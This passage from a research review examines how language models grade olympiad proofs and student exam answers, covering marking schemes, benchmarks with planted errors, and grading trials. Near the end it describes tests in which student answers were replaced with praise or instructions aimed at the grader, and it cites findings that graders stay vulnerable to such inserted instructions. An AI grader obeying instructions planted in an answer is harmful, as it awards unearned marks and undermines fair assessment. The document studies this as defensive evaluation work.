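| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 1.42 (+0.83) |

The study concludes that a strong model can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. A simpler explanation is that strict instructions lowered the marks of all three models by 0.3 to 0.4. This helped the two generous graders and hurt the third, which had no bias to correct. Strict instructions also lowered Kendall's tau for all three models, meaning they became worse at ranking the proofs. If the main benefit is lower marks overall, a teacher might get it by adjusting the marks against a few scripts marked by hand, without penalising unusual methods.

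*QED-Nano* complicates this explanation. On 438 MathArena solutions with human marks, GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.21 with the strict prompt, 1.43 with the flexible one and 1.56 with a simple one. A uniform difference in generosity doesn't affect this measure, so the strict prompt must have done more for this small model than lower all its marks equally. Strict instructions may therefore suit small graders after all. However, they put alternative solutions at risk of unfair marks, which the averages in both studies could hide.

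### RefGrader: adding the reference, then the scheme

Mahdavi and colleagues compared the full RefGrader procedure with simpler versions of it, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two test sets. For the first, they took 385 solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and USAMO, then removed most of those that had scored zero. These solutions came from MathArena, a project in which human judges mark models' solutions to recent competitions. The second set contained 90 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the olympiad's problems are chosen.

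The simplest version was a single prompt with a general description of each mark from 0 to 7. The next version added the most similar reference solution but no marking scheme. The other four added a marking scheme, either plain or with approachability scores, milestones, or both.

| Version | MathArena: MAE | QWK | Within one | Shortlist: MAE | QWK | Within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2.32 | 0.36 | 32% | 1.76 | 0.43 | 50% |
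| Reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 29% | 1.58 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Plain scheme | 1.49 | 0.67 | 63% | 1.26 | 0.70 | 66% |
| Approachability | 1.33 | 0.72 | 67% | 1.19 | 0.72 | 69% |
| Milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 63% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 68% |
| Both refinements | 1.50 | 0.68 | 61% | 1.36 | 0.64 | 63% |

On MathArena, giving the grader the reference solution without a marking scheme hardly helped. Its MAE of 2.27 was still worse than the 1.87 from giving every solution the average mark. On the Shortlist, the grader with only the reference narrowly beat this baseline, with an MAE of 1.58 against 1.68. All the versions with marking schemes easily beat the baseline on both sets.

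These results resemble those for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ProofBench, where its MAE was 2.11 with no context, 1.91 with the reference and 1.34 with both the reference and a marking scheme. The differences between the refinements are less certain, since approachability and milestones are nearly tied on the Shortlist and each is ahead on some measures on MathArena.

RefGrader's test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the scheme. The version without a scheme uses the single prompt with the reference added. The versions with schemes also have a longer grading prompt, with instructions to check the proof's structure, trace the consequences of each error and refuse credit for work that is "close but wrong". Some of the improvement from 2.27 to 1.49 may come from those instructions.

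Converting the Shortlist marks adds another distortion. The human markers used a scale from 1 to 4, which the researchers converted to 1, 3, 5 and 7. The scale defines its lowest grade as covering solutions worth 0 or 1, the next as 2 or 3, and the third as 4 or 5. Because the conversion always picks the higher value, a grader that correctly gives 0, 2 or 4 is counted as one mark off. This inflates the MAE of accurate graders and understates how much some others over-mark.

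### The largest gains are on weak solutions

On MathArena, every version separated solutions worth 6 or 7 from the rest quite well. But the single-prompt grader almost never gave a mark below 3, so it couldn't distinguish a solution with some progress from one with none. With a scheme, the marks for weak solutions fell towards their true values, and a simple cut-off separated solutions worth 0 or 1 from better ones with high accuracy.

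Mahdavi and colleagues dropped most of the MathArena solutions worth zero, so their averages probably understate this benefit. The single prompt rarely gives a mark below 3, so it is wrong by at least three marks on nearly every such solution, and including them would increase its average error the most.

ProofBench shows the same pattern. With no context, o3 overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 marks by an average of 1.7. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 marks more with both the reference solution and the marking scheme than with no context. The context therefore spread the marks out rather than lowering them all. For one proof of Problem B5 from the 2022 Putnam competition, o3 without context judged the argument essentially correct and gave it 7 marks. With context, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 mark.

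*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* also tested graders on 72 proofs by two small models. About 70% of the proofs deserved a zero. With no context, o3's MAE was 1.76, about twice the 0.85 that a grader would get by giving every proof a zero. With the reference solution and the marking scheme, o3's MAE fell by 72% to 0.49, compared with a 43% reduction on the main set.

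The study argues that graders overrate weak proofs because they can't solve the problems themselves. As evidence, it reports that o3 without context was 1.4 marks too generous on problems where o3's own proof earned at most 2. But most proofs are weak on problems that o3 can't solve, and one of the three proofs is o3's own failed attempt. To tell whether the overrating comes from the weakness of the proofs or from o3's inability to solve the problems, one would need to compare equally weak proofs on problems that o3 can and can't solve.

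A scheme should matter less when the grader only has to decide whether a proof is correct, and *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found that it did. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small 2025 model, judged 204 competition proofs as correct or incorrect. Its F1 score combined the share of accepted proofs that were correct with the share of correct proofs that it accepted. Adding a scheme raised this score only from 37 to 39 out of 100. With or without the scheme, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but about three-quarters of the proofs it accepted were wrong.

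The scheme did help on another of their tests, which used problems with a final answer, raising the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer from 60% to 92%. This is probably because the scheme reveals the answer, so the judge no longer has to work it out. Their proof result may also depend on the judge's strength. After they trained the model to judge proofs without schemes, giving it a scheme raised F1 from 69 to 73.

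*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a contrast that appears much larger, which it attributes partly to the added reference and guidelines and partly to averaging. Without a reference or guidelines, the best grader, o3, put only 54% of 1,000 solutions into the right one of four grade bands. With both, Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the experts' on two sets of problems. These correlations compare each model's average mark over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs largely cancel.

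In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's MAE without context was 30% of the scale, or about 2.1 marks out of seven. The other two studies found MAEs of 2.1 and 2.3 marks on different solutions with different human markers, so errors of about two marks seem typical of that model when it marks olympiad proofs without help.

For newer models, the evidence is more limited and the benefit looks smaller. Ospanov and colleagues tested 14 models on 48 solutions with planted errors. Giving the graders the reference solution and marking scheme raised QWK by only 0.06 on average, and some small models, such as GPT-5-mini, did better without them.

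### Does marking the same solution several times help?

For ProofGrader, the researchers ran o3 five times on each proof, with the reference and the scheme, and combined the marks. Single runs had an average MAE of 0.98. Taking the median of the five runs reduced the MAE to 0.926 and raised within-one agreement from 75.5% to 77.7%. Taking the mean gave the lowest RMSE and the best ordering but reduced within-one agreement to 69.7%, probably because the mean can be a fraction. For example, if the expert mark is 3, a whole mark of 4 counts as within one but a mean of 4.2 does not.

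The gain is small because most of the error is the same in every run. Suppose each run's error consists of a part common to all the runs and a random part that differs between them. The mean squared error from averaging $k$ runs is then

$$\text{MSE}_k=S+\frac{v}{k},$$

where $S$ is the contribution of the common part and $v$ that of the random part. The RMSE was 1.265 for a single run and 1.169 for the mean of five, so

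$$S+v=1.60,\qquad S+\frac{v}{5}=1.37,\qquad\text{which gives } v\approx0.29,\quad S\approx1.31.$$

Only about 18% of the squared error is random. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the RMSE only to about 1.14. (The study averages RMSE over problems, so this split is approximate.)

Mahdavi and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same version rarely helped on the Shortlist set, and only the approachability version improved consistently. This conflicts with ProofBench less than it seems to, because a gain of about 0.05 marks would be hard to detect on 90 solutions. Ospanov and colleagues also found a modest gain from repetition. When the graders had the reference and the scheme, taking the most common of 16 marks raised QWK by about 5% over a single run. They used a setting that makes a model's output less random, so repetition had less to correct.

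Combining *different* graders can help more, because their errors overlap less and $S$ is smaller. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged four versions of their procedure on the Shortlist, the MAE fell to 1.11, compared with 1.19 for the best single version, but within-one agreement fell from 69% to 65%. They report only this combination. A weak grader can make an average worse, and Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that averaging several judges generally did no better than the best judge alone at choosing between proofs.

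With a limited budget, adding a marking scheme takes priority over running the grader several times. On ProofBench, giving o3 a scheme reduced its MAE by 0.61 marks, and the same scheme can be reused for every candidate. Running o3 five times reduced the MAE by another 0.05 and multiplied the cost of marking each proof by five.

### Do extra stages add anything?

RefGrader has five stages and did much better than a single prompt. On ProofBench, however, extra stages made the strongest grader worse. In one test, the model first judged whether the proof was correct and listed its main errors, then used that output to choose a mark. All graders had the reference and the scheme:

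| Grader | One stage: MAE | Bias | Two stages: MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.07 | −0.10 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | +0.76 | 1.25 | +0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | +0.73 | 1.30 | +0.53 |

Like strict instructions, the extra stage lowered every grader's marks and helped only the generous graders. Looking for errors before choosing a mark probably makes a grader harsher. For o4-mini, within-one agreement didn't improve (67.6% with one stage and 66.7% with two), so most of its gain came from reducing large overestimates.

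In a three-stage version, the model marked the proof, criticised its own marking and then gave a final verdict. o3's MAE fell from 1.11 to 1.06 after the criticism and stayed there, still above the 0.96 of the ordinary single pass. o4-mini got slightly worse. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues also found no benefit from splitting a proof into steps and judging each one separately.

The two studies test different kinds of staging. In ProofBench's staged tests, the model later rereads the same proof with the same reference and scheme, plus its own earlier assessment. If it missed an error the first time, it may miss it again, and a wrong first verdict can mislead it. RefGrader's extra stages only prepare the reference and the scheme, and a single call then marks the proof. ProofBench's "single-pass" grader works in much the same way, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already written its schemes. Both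 studies get their best results by preparing a scheme first and then marking the proof in one pass.

Added information explains only part of why RefGrader's stages work. The reference solutions are new information, but on MathArena they hardly helped by themselves. The scheme helped much more, although it contains nothing that the model couldn't work out from the reference while marking. It may help because the model decides what each step is worth before it reads a persuasive but flawed solution, and then applies the same values to every solution. Neither study tests this directly. A simple test would be to have the model write one scheme before reading the candidate solution and another afterwards, and compare the marks.

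### How much of the agreement comes from sharing a scheme?

ProofBench's experts marked with the same schemes that the graders later received, so the experts and graders may agree partly because both followed them.

To test how much this matters, the researchers gave o3 new schemes and compared its marks with the same expert marks as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one new set, using the same prompt as for the originals, and o3 wrote another. In every condition, o3 also had the reference solution:

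| Scheme given to o3 | MAE | Within one | Bias | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one the experts used | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| New one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.16 | 70.0% | +0.22 | 0.52 |
| New one by o3 | 1.20 | 70.4% | +0.02 | 0.46 |
| None | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 | 0.48 |

Adding the experts' scheme to the reference reduced the MAE by 0.37 marks, while Gemini's new scheme reduced it by 0.17 and o3's by 0.13. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore disappeared when the grader and the experts no longer used the same scheme. The drop is too large to be random variation between runs, since the MAE of o3's repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.03.

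With Gemini's new schemes, o3 ranked the proofs at least as well as before. The main change was in how many marks it gave them, as expected if two reasonable schemes award marks for the same progress but in different amounts. With o3's own schemes, the ranking also got somewhat worse.

Another possible explanation is that the original schemes were better. The study's table labels them "human", although its text names Gemini 2.5 Pro as their author. If the experts corrected or selected them, quality would explain some of the difference. If they didn't, quality is unlikely to explain the first comparison, because the same model and prompt produced both sets. To find out, two groups of experts could mark the same proofs with different schemes, and the grader could then mark them with each scheme. If sharing a scheme is what matters, the grader will agree best with the group whose scheme it is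 using.

RefGrader found that adding a marking scheme reduced grading error even when the human markers hadn't used the same scheme. MathArena's judges had marked their solutions before RefGrader wrote any schemes, and the Shortlist markers used a general four-point scale. Compared with the reference solution alone, adding a plain scheme reduced the MAE by 0.78 marks on MathArena and by 0.32 on the Shortlist. Some of that reduction may come from the longer grading prompt.

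Which ProofBench figure applies depends on how people use the scheme. If an exam board requires all its markers to follow an approved scheme, 0.96 is the fairer estimate for o3, because the markers are meant to share a scheme. A teacher who generates a scheme and hopes to match an independent examiner's marks should expect something closer to 1.2. The experts' 87.5% within-one agreement has the same limitation, because both experts in each pair worked from one scheme.

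## Tests with planted errors and inspections of wrong marks

An average error of one mark shows little about which mistakes a grader overlooks. To find out, researchers can plant mistakes in a correct solution, so they know where the mistakes are and roughly how many marks to deduct. They can also reread the solutions that a grader and an expert marked very differently. In both kinds of study, graders give too much credit to flawed work that resembles the reference solution. Researchers who reread solutions also found marks that were needlessly harsh.

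### How Trojan-Bench plants its errors

Ospanov and colleagues built Trojan-Bench (October 2026), a set of 48 candidate solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. For each candidate, they drew a target mark at random and matched the parts of the reference solution to the scoring points. They then damaged enough parts to bring the mark down to the target.

In a worked example for Problem 1, about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, the candidate solution copies a correct proof that the last k digits are all greater than d, but leaves out the remark that nᵏ has at most k digits. The reader therefore can't tell whether there are other digits to check, and the solution loses one of the seven marks. Across the dataset, the most common of the 71 planted errors are logical gaps (27), misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors such as a wrong construction (12).

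Two experts independently marked all 48 solutions, using the scheme and the reference solution, and then discussed their differences to agree on a mark. Before the discussion, their QWK was 0.76, and 85% of their marks differed by at most one.

The experts' QWK of 0.76 looks too low given their Pearson correlation of 0.89, RMSE of 1.09 and almost complete lack of bias. The graders' results imply that the agreed marks had a standard deviation of about 2.3, and with that spread an RMSE of 1.09 would give a QWK of about 0.88. Perhaps the team calculated QWK for each problem and averaged the results. Whatever the reason, the experts were probably further ahead of the graders than their reported QWK suggests.

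### What the graders missed

Each grader marked every solution 16 times. This table uses the average of the 16 marks, rounded to a whole number, for a selection of the models:

| Grader | QWK without scheme and reference | QWK with both | Bias without | Bias with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 0.42 | 0.69 | −1.46 | −0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.43 | 0.68 | −0.25 | +0.44 |
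| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.85 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.63 | +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.21 | +1.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | 0.39 | 0.49 | +1.56 | +1.33 |
| GPT-5-Mini (2025) | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.08 | +1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 0.48 | 0.32 | −0.10 | +1.83 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (2026) | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.92 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 0.28 | 0.08 | +1.04 | +2.92 |

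No grader reached 0.70, even with the scheme and the reference. Without them, GPT-5-Mini did best, at 0.53. The experts differed from each other by 0.62 marks on average, while the most accurate grader in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 1.23.

Nine of these ten graders gave higher marks when they had the scheme and the reference. Across the 14 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested with and without them, the average bias rose from about −0.5 to +1.5, while the average MAE stayed at 2.0. In an appendix, they read the sign of the bias backwards and conclude that the scheme made graders stricter. On ProofBench, the same kind of context had lowered the marks.

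This difference probably comes from how the candidates were written. ProofBench's weak proofs are models' own failed attempts, which often lack steps that the scheme lists, so a grader can use the scheme to find what is missing. A Trojan-Bench candidate follows the reference solution, so nearly every scoring point has a passage that looks right, and the grader has to notice a small departure from the reference. This was much harder for Qwen3.5-27B. In another test, with the scheme and reference, its QWK was 0.80 on ProofBench but only 0.36 on Trojan-Bench, and its RMSE was 1.81 on ProofBench and 2.98 on Trojan-Bench.

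### When a marking scheme makes a grader worse

The scheme and reference lowered QWK for the last four graders in the table. Ospanov and colleagues looked closely at three of them: GPT-5-Mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-8B.

One case comes from Problem 6, where the task is to share a ring of cupcakes so that everyone gets a portion worth at least 1 to them. The reference solution divides the ring into groups of neighbouring cupcakes and links each person to every group they value at 1 or more. It then applies Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for pairing every person with a different group.

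In the damaged version, the links connect people to single cupcakes. Someone who values each cupcake at 0.3 has no links, although four cupcakes would satisfy them. The experts gave this solution 0.

Kimi-K2.5 gave the solution 0.69 marks on average without the scheme and listed the faulty graph as the first of six major problems. With the scheme, it gave 7 marks in all 16 runs and described the same graph as a viable reformulation. GPT-5-Mini identified the faulty graph with the scheme and withheld the marks for it, but gave partial credit for the later steps that use the graph. Its average rose from 0.75 without the scheme to 5.62 with it.

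Ospanov and colleagues' explanation is that a scheme splits the task into separate questions, which a weak grader can answer by matching words. If the scheme has a point for Hall's theorem and the candidate applies Hall's theorem, the grader awards the point. A grader without a scheme has to give one mark for the whole argument, so a fatal flaw near the start affects the whole mark. This explanation fits the cases well, although the team picked the cases with the widest gaps. But the grader's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview also penalised the faulty graph, gave full credit for the steps after it, and averaged 5.25.

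Some of this over-marking may come from a rule the graders weren't given. The team deliberately took more marks off for errors in fundamental parts, and noted that the 2026 USAMO schemes list such overarching deductions. That suggests the 2025 schemes, which the graders received, did not. The later steps in the cupcake solution come from a correct proof and may work again once a reader repairs the definition, so follow-through credit could justify some marks for them, but not a score of 7 out of 7.

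### Planting errors automatically

Writing proofs with planted errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also built a pipeline called TROJAN, which uses Claude Opus 4.6. The model receives a problem, its reference solution, its marking scheme and a target mark for each scoring point. It may copy the reference solution where the target is full marks. Elsewhere it has to plant a believable error whose severity matches the marks to be deducted. For example, it might leave a case unchecked to lose one mark of three, or omit an argument to lose all three.

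In a second call, Claude marks the draft point by point and suggests changes wherever the mark differs from its target. A third call makes the smallest edits that would remove the difference. The loop ends when two drafts in a row pass the critique, or after five rounds.

The pipeline produced 200 solutions to problems from four competitions. Two experts checked 50 of them, and 83% of the target marks were within one mark of the experts' marks. Because the other 17% were off by more than that, this set is a less reliable test than the handmade one.

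It is still useful for training graders. Training on it raised Qwen3.5-9B's QWK on the handmade solutions from 0.02 to 0.35. The training data included other damaged solutions to the same six problems, and when the team left those out, QWK reached only 0.23.

### MABGrader: an argument for every mark

Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the same mark in all 16 runs on 38 of the 48 solutions, so combining its runs could correct few marks. MABGrader instead gets variety from its prompts, which ask the model to argue for every mark from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments as a judge. The program converts each rating to a reward between 0 and 1 and, after 16 ratings in total, picks the mark with the best record.

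To choose which mark the judge should rate next, the program borrows a rule for the "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play next. In round $t$, the program rates the mark $g$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_g+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is the mark's average reward, $N_g$ is the number of times the judge has rated it, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. Ospanov and colleagues used $c=0.25$.

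Suppose that in the first eight rounds, which cover each mark once, the case for 5 marks gets the top reward of 1 and the case for 4 gets 0.75. In round 9 the second term is 0.52 for every mark, so the judge rates the case for 5 again. If the reward is only 0.5, the average for 5 falls to 0.75 and its total to 1.13. The total for 4 is then 1.29, so the judge rates the case for 4 next. The judge doesn't return to marks with poor first ratings unless the leading marks' ratings drop.

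The team compared MABGrader with single runs, with the most common of 16 marks, and with reward models (models trained to score outputs) that picked one of 16 gradings. All the graders had the scheme and the reference:

| Model | Best QWK among the alternatives | QWK with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
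| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MABGrader only ties with ProofGrader's prompt and a majority vote, and one of the reward-model versions has a slightly lower RMSE. The comparison also leaves out the rounded average of 16 runs, which reached 0.69 with this model. MABGrader helps most where the ordinary grader is far too generous. It cut the bias from +1.38 to +0.34 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and changed it from about +1.8 to −0.98 with Qwen3.5-27B.

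Most of the gain comes from arguing for every mark and rating the arguments. When Qwen3.5-27B's judge rated each of the eight arguments five times, without the bandit rule, QWK was 0.56, nearly the same as MABGrader's 0.57. The bandit rule uses 16 ratings instead of 40, for a total of 24 calls per solution including the eight that generate the arguments.

The rule for ties may also matter. One solution to Problem 5 had an index that was off by one. All 16 ordinary runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the solution 7, and one called the slip a minor typographical error. The experts gave it 5. MABGrader's judge gave full marks to both the argument for 7 and the argument for 5, and the program chose 5 because it was lower. In the paper's description, however, the algorithm breaks ties at random, which would sometimes have produced the wrong mark.

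### Six problems and one route through each

With 48 solutions, a correlation of 0.60 has an uncertainty range of about 0.4 to 0.75, even if we treat the solutions as independent, which they aren't, because all 48 answer the same six problems. The ranking of the better graders in Trojan-Bench is therefore uncertain. The team also chose MABGrader's value of $c$ using its results on these same solutions, although the other values they tried changed QWK by less than 0.05.

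The benchmark also doesn't test alternative solutions. Every candidate solution is derived from the reference solution, so a grader that wrongly penalises unfamiliar methods doesn't score any lower. MABGrader's arguments and ratings both rely on the reference, and might work less well for a solution that uses a different method. MABGrader can't run at all without a marking scheme and a reference solution.

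### Where ProofGrader and the experts disagreed

ProofBench's proofs contain errors that models made on their own. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a manual inspection of 50 of these proofs. They were chosen because ProofGrader, using o3 (2025), graded each proof five times and gave a mark at least two away from the expert mark in two or more of those runs.

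Proofs that looked complete accounted for much of the over-marking. ProofGrader gave a high mark to a solution to Problem 2 of the 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO) that had the sections, lemmas and final condition required by the scheme, but whose central claim was false because it had rewritten a key condition incorrectly. ProofGrader also gave too much credit to proofs that used sophisticated methods. For a 2023 APMO problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument from a "height function" without checking that certain paths don't cross, which the argument requires.

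In other cases ProofGrader found the faulty step but misjudged how serious the error was. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 relied on the claim that an expression is never negative. Simple counterexamples refute the claim, so the whole method fails, but ProofGrader tended to treat errors like this as missing justification.

These failures are much the same as those in Trojan-Bench, although here the grader was stronger and the errors were not planted. *QEDBENCH* also reports that judges rewarded authoritative-looking structure despite broken logic, and that changing the instructions had little effect.

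Trojan-Bench shows less about harsh marking, which was just as common in ProofBench. For example, one solution to a 2022 Putnam problem received the double penalty described earlier. It analysed several cases correctly but ended with an expression that contradicted them.

ProofGrader could also require needless detail. In Problem 1 of the 2023 USAMO, a candidate mislabelled a point in an otherwise valid coordinate proof. ProofGrader then treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unproven, although a human marker would have seen what the candidate meant.

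ProofGrader made errors in both directions on geometry proofs. A geometric proof often runs from similar triangles to ratios to a statement about lines meeting at a point, so a grader that misjudges one early step may misjudge everything after it. Algebra and geometry each made up about a quarter of the failures, but the study doesn't report how many problems were in each subject, so these shares don't show whether ProofGrader fails more often in either one. The study also doesn't report how many failures there were of each kind. Since the team picked the 50 proofs for their large disagreements, the inspection is better evidence of how ProofGrader fails than of how often.

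### Marking proofs by the same model

The study also broke down the errors of three graders by the model that wrote the proof. Each had the reference and the scheme and marked once. The table gives the MAE:

| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 1.50 |

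Each grader was least accurate on its own model's proofs. Favouritism can't be the whole reason, because o3 marked its own proofs too harshly.

The full ProofGrader, with five runs of o3, shows the same pattern. It was more than one mark off on 28.9% of o3's proofs, against 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two models. The study takes this as a sign that o3 is biased towards or against its own work. But o3's proofs may also have been harder to mark. The experts gave them about 2.9 marks on average, compared with 2.5 for Gemini's and 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1's, so more of them probably deserved partial credit, which is harder to judge than a zero. Comparing proofs with the same expert mark would separate the two explanations.

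### Changes of wording and inserted instructions

A fair grader should give answers the same mark if they differ only in wording. In January 2026, Deng, Farber and colleagues tested this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* with Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model. The model graded short answers to school science questions, which are much simpler to mark than proofs. It was given the question, a reference answer and a description of the possible grades.

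Paraphrasing the answers or adding stray hyphens made almost no difference. Typing errors, scanning errors and irrelevant extra words reduced accuracy somewhat, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it the most. But the program that chose the synonyms damaged some answers. It turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which the grader correctly marked wrong. Another answer, about the hardness of topaz, became barely readable, and the grader rejected it for naming quartz, which the answer never mentioned. Part of the drop therefore reflects damaged answers, and the experiment can't show how much.

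This grader had more trouble with finer grades than with rewording. Its accuracy was 76% with two categories, correct and incorrect, and 57% with five. Deng and colleagues also ran it ten times on each answer and withheld the grade if too few runs agreed. With five categories, the strictest agreement threshold left 46% of the answers for people to mark, and accuracy on the rest was still only 64%, so the grader could be consistently wrong, as Gemini was on Trojan-Bench.

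They then replaced whole answers with empty phrases, praise for the answer itself, or instructions to the grader. The grader rejected more than 90% of these, but 9.6% of the answers that consisted only of the word "solution" got at least partial credit. In one case, the grader praised the student for explaining why two cups of liquid had the same mass, when the grader had supplied that explanation itself, apparently from the reference answer.

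These replacements are a fairly easy test because they contain no science. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) found in June that graders built on several newer models were still highly vulnerable to inserted instructions, so the January result does not justify assuming that a grader is safe from such instructions.

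## Marking trials on real student exams

Most tests so far have used typed solutions, many of them written by models. Students' exam scripts contain crossed-out lines, sketches, half-finished arguments and answers in the wrong place. Many of these scripts deserve partial credit, and human markers often disagree about how much.

### Two trials from 2024

*Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) studied the exam papers of 252 students at ETH Zurich. The exam had four problems worth 65 points in total. Two teaching assistants marked each problem with a scheme that attached points and half-points to steps of the sample solution, and their marks served as the standard. For the first problem, the researchers turned the marked-up solution into a table of 22 scoring points.

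The grader, GPT-4-32k (2023), could read only text, so other software first transcribed the handwriting. The grader marked each script ten times. When given the table of 22 points, it often left some out or gave more points than were available, so the program had to repeat the call. The team also tried giving it the sample solution and asking for one mark per problem, but it often added up the parts incorrectly. Asking for one mark per lettered part was more reliable but missed finer distinctions.

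The grader also had trouble judging the 22 points separately. Its marks for different points rose and fell together much more than the assistants' did, which Kortemeyer and colleagues attribute to a tendency to judge the work as a whole. In one script, its total nearly matched the assistants', but partly by luck, because it gave an average of 0.39 points for a result that the assistants had given nothing and only half the credit for a table value that they had accepted in full.

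*Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (Chen and Wan, 2024) used typed rather than handwritten answers. Students in an introductory physics course explained how they had solved three exam questions, which gave 96, 83 and 77 answers. A human-written scheme gave each question three yes-or-no scoring points, and two people marked every answer independently. GPT-4o (2024) received the scheme but no reference solution. It marked each answer five times, and the program kept the most common set of verdicts.

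GPT-4o matched a human marker on all three points in 66% to 82% of answers, depending on the question and the marker, while the two humans matched each other in 70% to 74%. These results somewhat overstate GPT-4o's agreement with the markers, because Chen and Wan revised the scheme's wording for two questions after studying its errors on the same answers. They also removed ten correct answers to the third question that used the law of cosines instead of splitting momentum into components, so the trial doesn't test alternative solutions for that question.

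On the second question, about a ball launched by a spring, GPT-4o withheld credit from students who left out the final elastic energy, which was zero. It also misjudged students who measured height from a different starting level. After Chen and Wan described both cases in the scheme, the share of answers on which GPT-4o differed from both humans fell from 19% to 8%. On the third question, agreement got worse with extra explanation that an instructor wrote in advance, but improved when the explanation addressed errors GPT-4o had made.

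### What agreement means when the markers disagree

Chen and Wan's percentages make it possible to separate the answers on which the humans agreed from the rest. These are the counts for the final version of each scheme:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on which the humans agreed | 71 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-4o matched both | 61 (86%) | 56 (93%) | 46 (85%) |
| Answers on which the humans disagreed | 25 | 23 | 23 |
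| GPT-4o matched one of them | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-4o matched neither | 3 | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4o did better on the answers with a clear human verdict than the headline figures suggest, but its record on the disputed answers means very little. In the first question, every disagreement between the humans concerned only one of the three scoring points. Each point is marked yes or no, so GPT-4o was bound to match one human on the disputed point, even if it chose at random.

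The same difficulty arises with total marks. In the first round of Tang and colleagues' physics trial, the four instructors and GPT-4o used the skills-based scheme to mark ten handwritten answers to the projectile question. The intraclass correlation was 0.88 among the instructors and 0.89 with GPT-4o as a fifth marker. On the three mid-level scripts, it was only 0.28 among the instructors and 0.30 with GPT-4o.

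The paper describes these values as the reliability of the markers' average. However, the published marks reproduce them only with the formula for a single marker, so an average over four instructors would be more reliable than 0.88 or 0.28 suggests. The paper doesn't label the three mid-level scripts either, but the three nearest the middle of the range reproduce both figures:

| Script | Instructors' marks out of 18 | GPT-4o's mark |
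|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9, 11, 12, 14 | 13 |
| 6 | 12, 13, 13, 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 11, 14, 16, 16 | 18 |

GPT-4o marked one script more harshly than every instructor did and another more generously than every instructor did, yet the correlation rose slightly. One reason is that GPT-4o's marks moved the scripts' averages further apart, and the formula counts that spread as a real difference between scripts. With so few scripts, a stable correlation is not evidence that the model's marks are acceptable.

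The drop in correlation to 0.28 also overstates how much more the instructors disagreed on the three middle scripts. Their marks had an average standard deviation of 2.1 on these scripts and 1.5 on the other seven. The correlation fell so far mainly because the three scripts deserved similar marks, so there were few real differences to detect.

Across the ten scripts, GPT-4o's marks differed from the instructors' average by a mean of 1.4 marks and were 0.9 marks higher overall. Each instructor's marks, compared in the same way with the average of the other three, differed by 0.9, 1.3, 1.3 and 2.7 marks. (One published mark is 20 out of 18, presumably a typing error, but it has little effect on these figures.) GPT-4o was therefore about as close to the instructors as they were to each other, though slightly more generous. On the three middle scripts, its gap widened to 2.6 marks, compared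 with an average of 2.0 for the instructors.

In the second round, the instructors marked ten other scripts with the checklist scheme, and their marks on the mid-level scripts had a correlation of 0.89. The clearer scheme probably helped, although a wider spread of marks in that group would also raise the correlation. With GPT-4o as a fifth marker, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.90, depending on the model's randomness setting.

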